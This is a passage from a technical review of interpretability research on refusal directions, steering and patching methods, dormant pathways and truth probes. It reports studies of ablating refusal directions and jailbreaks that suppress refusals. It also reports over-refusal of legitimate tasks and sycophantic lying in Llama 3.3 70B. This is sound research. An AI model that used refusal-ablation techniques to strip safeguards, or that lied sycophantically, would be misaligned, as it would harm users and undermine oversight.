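The English direction therefore had a fairly stable effect, but the method did not find equally useful directions in every language. The paper's explanation is that safety training carried over poorly to Bashkir and Tajik, so the directions found there are too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language. This seems plausible, because a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests contains little about refusal if the model rarely refuses either kind. If the explanation is correct, high compliance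 in Bashkir or Tajik is weaker evidence for the English direction than high compliance in Belarusian, since the model presumably complied with many Bashkir and Tajik requests anyway.

### Several directions and several kinds of refusal

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the idea that only one direction controls refusal. It looks for a cone, which is the set of all vectors

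λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least 0,

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another and every vector in the set controls refusal. The paper found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Two directions can thus have a cosine of 0 and both cause refusals. They need not correspond to different mechanisms, because later layers may combine their effects. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, notes that identifying distinct mechanisms requires taking account of non-linear effects as well as angles.

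The refusal direction also depends on why the model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of request, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for safety-related categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

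Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. On Gemma 2 9B, it made the model refuse 92 to 100 percent of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100 percent of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not a person. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob. The refusal rates were similar partly because the steering was strong enough to make the model refuse nearly everything, which left little room for them to differ. At lower strengths, the directions for categories unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

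Ablation gave a very different result. In Gemma, ablating the direction for a single category turned at most 14 percent of refusals into other responses, while ablating one computed from all 11 categories turned 81 percent. In the two-coordinate example, too, adding (1, 1) had a stable effect and ablating it did not. Adding a large enough vector can push almost any activation into a region where the model refuses, but ablation removes only the part of the activation that lies along the vector. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues also found a small set of refusal features shared by many categories and a larger number specific to one or a few. A shared core like this would explain both results.

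Refusals that look alike can have different internal causes. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared justified refusals with over-refusals, in which a model declines a legitimate task because the text looks dangerous, such as classifying the sentiment of a violent sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted well for refusals of harmful requests, and ablating it reduced them from 68 to 20 percent. The average direction for over-refusals varied from task to task and had a cosine of at most about 0.4 with the harmful-request direction. Ablating the harmful-request direction therefore removed fewer over-refusals than justified refusals, the opposite of what a developer would want when trying to make a model less overcautious.

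### Representing harm and refusing are different things

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, address the ambiguity in the yoga example. They found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the instruction was harmful.

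A model's internal judgement of harm and its refusal can also differ without steering. The model may refuse a request it internally judges to be harmless. *Minionese* summarises findings that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. A harmfulness direction might therefore detect harmful requests better than a refusal direction when the refusal direction fails to produce a refusal.

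If adding either direction makes a model refuse, we cannot determine from refusal rates alone which concept the direction represents. We have to measure the model's judgement of harm separately.

### What determines the effect in a given context

The refusal studies show that effects vary, but they do not offer a general explanation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, by Or Shafran and Mor Geva, derives a general explanation from the way a model converts logits into probabilities.

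Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The expression of the concept is r·p, the total probability of its tokens. Adding αv to the activation changes the logits z by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The probability of token i then changes by approximately

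Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ).

A token thus becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding up these changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance between r and the logit changes. Since a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation,

change in expression ≈ α × σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv).

The subscript p means that tokens count in proportion to their probability. Shafran and Geva call σₚ(Jv) the direction's capacity, which measures how strongly moving along the direction changes the output overall. The second factor, σₚ(r), is the concept's responsiveness. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is low when the concept is very unlikely or already almost certain. The third factor is alignment, which is positive if the direction favours the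 concept's tokens over others and negative if it favours the others.

An invented example with three possible tokens, "cannot", "Sure" and "The", shows how each factor can limit the effect. Only "cannot" expresses refusal. The probabilities and logit changes are listed in the same order as the tokens. The logit changes are given for α = 1, but the example uses α = 0.1.

| Probabilities | Logit changes | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P("cannot") |
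|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | +1, −1, 0 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.83 | +0.026 |
| 0.002, 0.698, 0.3 | +1, −1, 0 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.16 | +0.0003 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | +0.5, +1, 0 | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.002 |

When "cannot" starts with a probability of 0.002, the same logit changes have almost no effect. In the last row, steering raises the logit of "cannot" but makes the word less likely, because the logit of "Sure" rises more. The three factors are not independent, because they all depend on the token probabilities. The first two rows therefore differ in capacity and alignment even though their logit changes are identical.

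### Results for 50 concepts in four models

Shafran and Geva tested the account on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. They first examined each factor separately.

In a typical context, the output was sensitive to effectively 23 to 47 directions in activation space, depending on the model, or only about 1 percent of the dimensions. Directions found by difference in means had 26 percent more capacity than those found by linear probes, which may partly explain why they steered better in *AxBench*.

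Steering had a limited effect because nearly all the probability it added went to tokens that were already fairly likely. At strengths that kept the text fluent, the top 2.5 percent of tokens received about 94.5 percent of the increase. Steering along random directions produced the same pattern, so the limit seems to come mostly from the context.

To study alignment, one paper computed the direction that would best promote a concept in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles. In most models, their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. When the best direction from one context was tested in a second, its alignment was at most 40 percent of that of the second context's own best direction, and less than 10 percent in early layers.

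The main experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. Shafran and Geva steered each passage with the concept's difference in means at one of the last eight tokens, and measured the change in the concept's probability at the end. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each of three factors, which were capacity, responsiveness and alignment. With the other two factors high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding the concept's direction made the concept less likely. When all three were low, the effect was almost zero.

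Some of this follows from the mathematics. If an effect is approximately the product of three numbers, it must be small when one of them is close to zero and negative when only the alignment is negative. The experiment also shows that the approximation works at useful steering strengths and that the factors vary enough between ordinary passages to matter. Comparing the top and bottom quarters makes the differences look larger than they would be between typical contexts.

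In a more demanding test, Shafran and Geva used the formula to predict where steering would work in longer texts. As the model generated up to 50 tokens, they steered only a quarter of the positions at each step. Steering the positions with the highest predicted effect gave better results than steering random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, with an average improvement of 44 percent. Steering those with the lowest predicted effect gave results 15.5 percent worse than random.

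### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva used these findings to train what they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they averaged the model's sensitivity over many contexts and kept the directions with the most capacity, up to 128. They then trained an ordinary linear probe, projecting its weights back into the space spanned by those directions after each training step. The probe could therefore use only information along directions to which the output was sensitive.

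The median steering score was higher than with ordinary probes by 118 percent for Gemma, 57 percent for Qwen, 23 percent for Mistral and 17 percent for Llama. The median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Much of what an ordinary probe learns therefore seems to improve detection slightly but add little to steering.

Causal probes often performed only about as well as difference in means, a much simpler method. The detection test used new examples of the same kind as the training data, so it does not show whether a causal probe would keep working in a context that broke a spurious correlation. In the two-coordinate example, a probe restricted to directions that affect the output can still learn the role-play format if the later layers use that format.

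### Does a direction have an effect of its own?

Shafran and Geva conclude that a direction's causal influence depends on the context and the remaining computation, and so is not an intrinsic property of the direction. In one sense this is true of any non-linear network, because the effect of a small change to an activation depends on the activation's other components. It also fits Woodward's definition of a causal effect as relative to background circumstances.

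Some effects are less fragile than others. The English refusal direction worked in several languages, and adding any of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions caused refusals of almost every kind of request. One possible reason is that these experiments all began with a user's request to a chat model. Refusal is often a plausible way to start a reply, so responsiveness may be fairly high there, whereas a random passage of web text may have no natural place to express trust. The refusal experiments also used much larger interventions, for which the formula for small changes may not hold. Even causal probes rely on some stability across contexts, because their directions come from averaging over many contexts.

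Shafran and Geva's measure also suits concepts with distinctive words, such as places, better than behaviours such as refusal. They identified a concept by tokens that appeared in texts expressing it and never in neutral texts. But a model can refuse politely without using any distinctive word, or use "cannot" while complying. For such behaviours, low alignment with a list of words might mean only that the model is expressing the concept in other words.

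The three factors are still useful for diagnosing why a direction fails in a particular context, because different causes call for different responses. If the model's safety training hardly covers Bashkir, refusal words may be so unlikely that no direction of moderate strength would help. If refusal words are reasonably likely but the English direction has low alignment in Bashkir, a different direction could work. A developer who measured only the refusal rate would see the same weak effect in both cases.

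## Can a direction change behaviour without being the concept?

A direction can change behaviour in every context even if the model never uses it without intervention. In the earlier two-coordinate example, steering with (1, 1) changed behaviour through the role-play format, and a context that separated deception from role-play showed that the direction was mislabelled. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a case that is harder to detect, in which a vector combines a feature that tracks the concept but has no effect on behaviour with another that affects behaviour but normally never varies.

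### A dormant pathway

The problem arises in activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores an activation from that run, inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". One can also copy only the score on a direction v of length one. The patched activation is then

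h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h is the original activation and h′ comes from the other run. Patching seems safer than steering at an arbitrary strength, because the new score is one that the model produced on a real input. But the patched activation as a whole may be one that the model never produces.

For example, suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, (a, b). The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every request, though changing it can change the output. A separate path that bypasses this layer supplies a third number, c, which is also 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The model refuses if c + 2b is positive. Since b is always 0, c alone determines whether the model refuses.

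Suppose we copy the score on (1, 1) from a harmful request at (1, 0) into a harmless one at (−1, 0). Scaled to length one, the direction is (1, 1)/√2, so the two scores are 1/√2 and −1/√2. They differ by √2, so patching adds (1, 1) to the harmless request's activation, moving it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This raises b from 0 to 1 and c + 2b from −1 to 1. The model then refuses the harmless request, as it would if it had classed the request as harmful, but through a pathway that it was not using.

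Makelov and colleagues use "causally disconnected" for features like a and "dormant" for features like b. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, because later layers don't use a, and patching b replaces 0 with 0. Patching along (cos θ, sin θ) raises b by 2 cos θ sin θ, or sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will therefore find (1, 1).

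### Passing both tests

The table shows how three directions do on four common tests in this example.

| Direction | AUROC for harmful requests | Patching | Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | No effect | Changes refusals | No effect |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | Changes refusals | Changes refusals | Changes refusals |

The direction (1, 1) tracks the concept only through a and changes behaviour only through b, so it passes the tests of readout and causal effect even though neither a nor b passes both. Testing in other contexts may not reveal this. If a tracks harm and b stays at 0 in every context, (1, 1) has a stable readout and a stable effect, and a search for the most effective direction will find it each time.

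Requiring a vector to pass both tests can favour the misleading one. Steering with (0, 1) has the same effect as steering with (1, 1), because the two vectors differ only in a. A researcher who also wanted the vector to detect harmful requests would choose (1, 1), and might then conclude that the model uses this layer's representation of harm to decide whether to refuse. By Woodward's conditions, patching is a clean intervention on the sum a + b but not on a.

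The risk depends on how researchers find the direction. Difference in means gives (2, 0) here, which identifies harm perfectly but has no effect on the output, so steering with it would reveal the problem. Methods that train a direction to change the output are more likely to produce the mixture.

### Checks that expose it

Makelov and colleagues recommend splitting the direction into a disconnected part, which later computation ignores, and the remainder. If patching along the remainder has little effect, the original result depended on the disconnected part. In the example, the remainder is (0, 1), and patching along it does nothing. They also compare how much ordinary activations vary along each part, which in the example would show that b never changes. Copying the whole activation is another useful check. Replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) leaves b at 0, so the model still complies, even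 though copying only one direction from the same activation made it refuse.

They applied these checks to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. A typical test sentence mentions Mary and John going to a shop and then John giving a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should complete it with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. An earlier analysis had worked out much of how the model does this. Some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. These heads add the signal to the residual stream, a running total that every part of the model adds to, and later heads read it.

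Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. It found two directions for the name's position, one in the residual stream and one inside the layer-8 MLP. This MLP has 3,072 units and sits between the two groups of heads, and the earlier analysis had found that it contributes little. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, measured by the gap between the two names' logits. A figure above 100 percent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the patch.

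| What the patch copied | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The residual-stream direction passed both checks, because removing its disconnected part hardly changed the result and copying the whole activation had a similar effect. The MLP direction failed both. A modest change of context would not have exposed it, since the test sentences already used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so that it held nothing learned about names, the search still found a direction, with an even stronger effect.

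Much of an MLP's activation space can be disconnected from the model's output. This MLP compresses its 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the total, cannot affect anything later. Disconnected directions are harder to identify in the residual stream, where researchers look for most concept directions. Makelov and colleagues found no direction there without a downstream effect, so they defined the disconnected part of a direction as the part that did not affect three attention heads known to be important for the task. Researchers who study deception or refusal often do not know which heads are important for those behaviours.

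Directions in the residual stream should be less prone to the problem, however, because every earlier update to a token passes through the stream. None can bypass it at that token as c bypassed the layer in the example. The problem can still occur, because later layers can take information from other tokens.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test can reject a direction that the network uses. Their counterexample is a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The original paper treats the third number as the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0) as the illusory one.

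The faithful direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part keeps 20 percent of the effect. For example, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to classify the faithful direction as an illusion.

The 20 percent figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the second part to that length restores the output to 5. But the test still can't properly distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one in this network, because both pass with rescaling, and without it the illusory direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the faithful one.

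Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in their small network, where rotating the coordinates would swap the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. The example with a, b and c is similar, because the model's usual route lies outside the layer. The counterexample is therefore a good reason not to rely on the test when all the routes run through the same activation, but it does not explain away the GPT-2 result.

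Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 effect is too small to matter, because patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time. They point out that the logit gap can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example when the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 usually starts with a much larger gap, equivalent to odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7 percent of it reduces the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large change for one component even though it rarely changes the answer.

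Their criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed its factual answers, for example from Paris to Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As the critics point out, such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

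The two groups also disagree about whether to call these pathways illusions. Wu and colleagues think they reflect how the network actually spreads information over many units. One description of the refusal example supports this view. The activation (1, 0) is the sum of (½, ½) and (½, −½), so one could say that the layer represents harm along two directions, one that raises b by a half and one that lowers it by a half, and that these two effects always cancel.

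The algebra is consistent with either two cancelling effects or no effect. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of cancelling effects. Either way, the layer has no net effect on the unpatched model's behaviour. A developer could use (1, 1) to control refusals, but it would be wrong to say that the model refused a request because of its score on (1, 1).

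### Sufficiency and necessity

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it, or copying its score from another run, produces the behaviour. It is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. Steering and patching test sufficiency, and ablation tests necessity. A direction often meets one condition but not the other. When Joad and colleagues added any one of their 11 refusal directions to Gemma, the model refused almost everything, but ablating any one of them stopped few refusals.

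Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early attempt to test whether a language model needs a property to make its predictions. Probes had shown that models' activations contain grammatical information, but not that the models use it. Elazar and colleagues removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of Google's BERT and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. To remove the property, they trained a linear classifier to detect it, removed the direction the classifier used, and repeated this until linear classifiers could no longer detect the property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They found that how well a probe could detect a property did not reliably predict how much the model relied on it.

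The repetition matters in the refusal example. Ablating (1, 1) moves harmful requests from (1, 0) to (½, −½) and harmless ones from (−1, 0) to (−½, ½). The sum c + 2b is then 0 for both, so the model stops refusing harmful requests. The direction therefore seems both necessary and sufficient, even though the model was not using it.

But a probe can still separate the two kinds of request along (1, −1). Removing that direction too moves every request to (0, 0), which returns b to 0, and the model refuses harmful requests again. The model behaves normally without any information about harm in this layer, so it did not need that information, although a researcher who ablated only the first direction would have concluded that it did.

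Ablation can also miss a direction that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues cite work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, who found that normally inactive components can take over when someone removes another component. The behaviour then continues, even though the direction contributed to it before the ablation.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering also may not single out one vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call a steering vector identifiable if no vector in a different direction has exactly the same effects. For small interventions, adding αv changes the logits by about αJv, with J the matrix of derivatives in Shafran and Geva's formula. If there is a vector n for which Jn = 0, then

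J(v + n) = Jv,

so v and v + n have the same effect. Any multiple of n also works, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

This argument holds for one prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt, and the proof assumes that a vector with no effect on one prompt has no effect on any. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that this gap is serious. The output was sensitive to few directions in any one context, so many vectors should be nearly equivalent there. But the best directions differed greatly between contexts, so a vector that does nothing in one context may affect the output in another.

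Testing in several contexts can therefore rule out some alternatives. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and a logit depends on the first coordinate in one context and on the sum of the first two in another. In the first context, every vector (1, s, t) has the same effect as (1, 0, 0). In the second, the effect of (1, s, t) is 1 + s, so only vectors with s = 0 still match (1, 0, 0). A third context in which the logit depends on the third coordinate would leave only (1, 0, 0). Adding contexts does not help if later layers ignore a coordinate in all of them, as in the refusal example, where steering could not distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 1) however many contexts were tested.

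Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran an experiment on Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness and humour, then mixed each one with a random vector at right angles to it, keeping the vector's length about the same. They scored the generated texts using lists of typical words and features such as sentence length. Average scores for the original and mixed vectors differed by only 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama.

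This is weak evidence that the vectors steer equally well. The random vectors alone scored 96 to 101 percent as high as the originals, which suggests that the scores barely reflect steering. The result does not fit the theory either, because a vector that makes no difference when added to v should also do nothing by itself. The researchers had also expected the scores under the two vectors to be highly correlated, but with ten random vectors per trait, the average correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41.

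The refusal cones and Braun and colleagues' vectors are better evidence, because in both cases directions with low or zero cosine similarity had similar effects. The effects were not shown to be identical in either case, but they were similar enough that steering successfully with a vector cannot establish that it is the only one for its concept.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four assumptions, any of which they argue would make the vector unique apart from its length:

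- The model's traits vary independently, do not follow normal distributions, and combine linearly in the activations.
- The true vector has only a few entries that are not zero.
- Researchers observe the trait in several environments where spurious correlations change but the true signal stays the same.
- The vectors in successive layers have a consistent relationship that researchers know or can estimate.

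These conditions draw on results from statistics and signal processing, and the paper does not test whether they work for steering vectors. The third resembles the assumption behind invariant causal prediction. It requires the model to represent the trait in the same way in every environment, but whether the model does so is often what researchers want to find out. It also requires environments that break the right correlations, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem shows that a few environments may not be enough.

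### Matching any network to any algorithm

A direction is one simple way to connect a concept to a network's activations. Causal abstraction is a more general theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. An alignment map specifies where the network represents these intermediate results. Researchers change one intermediate result in the algorithm, patch the corresponding part of the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do.

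Researchers usually use linear maps, but the theory does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without a restriction on the maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Every layer's activations differ for different inputs.
3. Some setting of each layer can produce any given output.
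4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the change, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the map computed the answer.

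Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using a name task like the one Makelov and colleagues studied. Flexible non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

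This is some reason to trust linear maps more, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may have learned part of it. Allowing only linear maps may miss concepts that a model represents in another way, but allowing any map makes a successful match uninformative.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but still say that a network implements every algorithm that matches it in this way. They argue that the match would, in principle, let someone control the network and predict the results of interventions. But they say that not every such match is a good explanation. Researchers usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do on new inputs or after more training.

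They give the example of a child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of facial expressions. If the child does this by judging whether the two items in each pair are the same, we would expect the child to manage pairs of up and down arrows too. If the child fails, the original explanation was too broad. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues argue that a good map should use representations native to the network, so that it keeps predicting behaviour on new inputs. They think this partly supports restricting maps to linear ones, but that the right restriction may vary with the system and the task.

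The Pythia experiments support using generalisation as a test. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the flexible maps had low accuracy. Some such maps are very hard to learn, as Geiger and colleagues suggest, but others are not. In the object-matching task, the accuracy of non-linear maps stayed near 50 percent for one of the three algorithms and was nearly perfect for the other two.

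However, generalisation does not rule out a dormant pathway. The direction inside GPT-2's MLP kept its effect with new names, objects, places and templates. Unlike a lookup table, which fails on inputs it has not stored, a dormant pathway can work in a new context for the same reason that it worked in the old one. To rule one out, researchers also need to know how the activations vary without intervention, and which parts of them later layers use.

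## Are the directions that stay stable the ones the model uses?

A stable readout does not show that the model uses a direction, so researchers have to measure stability and causal effect in the same model. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) did this for relations between words in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, and Ying and colleagues did it for truth. In both studies, the most stable vectors did not have the largest causal effect.

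### Two rankings of attention heads

Opiełka and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it should answer "dirty". They used seven relations, which they call concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models.

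Each attention head adds a vector to the activation of the last token, and they ranked every head in two ways. The causal ranking uses activation patching. They corrupted a prompt so that its examples no longer illustrated the relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", and then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer, here "dirty", averaged over all the relations and formats. Adding up the outputs of the top few heads gives a function vector, an idea Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024.

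The stability ranking uses the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for each pair of prompts. A head scores well if its outputs are more similar for prompts that share a relation than for prompts that don't, whatever their formats. The score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with 1 for each pair that shares a relation and 0 for every other pair. Summing the outputs of the top-ranked heads gives a concept vector.

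In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Among vectors from the same type of question, the average cosine was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors, so concept vectors still carried some information about format. The contrast persisted when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers were not the only cause.

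### How separate are the two sets?

The table shows how many heads the two rankings share, next to the number that two random lists of the same length would share on average.

| Model | Shared in top 20 | Expected by chance | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
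| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

In Llama 3.1 70B, the 20 heads with the largest effects and the 20 most stable heads have none in common, but the model has 5,120 heads, so two random lists of 20 would usually share none either. Among the top 100, the overlap is about three to seven times what we would expect by chance. So heads with large effects are more likely than other heads to be stable, perhaps partly because both kinds occur in similar layers. Still, a model's most effective heads are mostly not its most stable ones.

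### Steering "salty" towards "sweet"

To compare how well the vectors steer models, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed examples of translation into French with examples of another relation. Without steering, models tended to translate the final word. In one prompt, which mixed antonyms with translations and ended with "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 percent and "sweet" only 2 percent. The researchers then added a vector for the other relation to the last token's activation. The table shows which tokens gained most from antonym vectors computed in each format.

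| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" and "dou", the starts of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The French function vector conveyed "antonym" and "French" together, while the multiple-choice one mostly conveyed how a multiple-choice answer begins. Function vectors from Spanish prompts also made French words more likely in the larger models, so they probably carried a general signal for translation or a foreign language. Concept vectors were more consistent, and those from English prompts even raised the probability of Spanish antonyms in Spanish prompts.

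Concept vectors usually had weaker effects than this example suggests. Across relations, function vectors from English open-ended prompts generally had larger effects on these English prompts, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. The researchers also used antonym prompts to choose the steering strength and the number of heads, picking the settings with the best average effect across formats.

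Function vectors that are tied to one format can still be stable over a narrower range of contexts. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings of each task. Each vector was the difference between the mean activations with and without worked examples, which is not quite the same as a sum of head outputs. In the Gemma models, vectors for forming plurals were at least 99 percent accurate on new wordings. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the three strongest tasks fell by less than 10 points. Rewording a question seems to matter much less than turning it into a multiple-choice question.

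### Patching and removal give different answers

Concept vectors can affect the output, since they made "sweet" the likely answer, but they did this only when the prompt already contained examples of the relation. When the prompt gave a word with no examples, they had almost no effect, whereas function vectors could still make the model do the task.

Patching did not pick out the concept-vector heads either. The original patching had copied activations between prompts of the same format, which might have favoured format-specific heads, so Opiełka and colleagues repeated it across all six pairings of source and target format in Llama 3.1 70B. In every pairing, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one of the top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. They concluded that function-vector heads are the main causal drivers in every format.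 The evidence for this is good for open-ended targets, where the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 12 to 41 percentage points. For multiple-choice targets, the best head raised it by only 1 or 2 points, so patching found hardly any causal effect from either set of heads.

A head can also matter without passing this test, because patching tests whether a head is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. They re-ranked the heads for this task and compared each removal with removing the same number of random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal. Removing concept-vector heads lowered it by up to 20.7 points more than random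 removal, and over the first 30 percent of heads removed, the drop was larger than random in all 17 models.

The stable heads therefore seem to contribute to the model's performance. How much is uncertain, because the 20.7-point loss came after removing almost a fifth of all heads, and lists that long probably include many function-vector heads. Pinier and colleagues also found that accuracy can fall while the stable information remains intact. When they removed 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols from Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of the later concept-vector heads.

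### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues studied five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, Llama 3.3 70B answered a science question, then answered it again after a user claiming expertise suggested an answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the expectation and counted as the lie.

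Probes trained on any one of the five types worked on the others, but they scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds. The covariance-weighted cosine between probes predicted nearly all of this pattern. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So a stable readout existed, but training on one dataset at a time had not found it.

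They then separated general directions from specific ones with a two-stage version of the repeated removal used in amnesic probing:

1. Remove probe directions repeatedly, using all the datasets together. These are the general directions. The first classified 85 percent of logical statements correctly and did better on everything else.
2. With the general directions gone, do the same on one dataset at a time. These specific directions were accurate on their own dataset and mostly near chance on the others.

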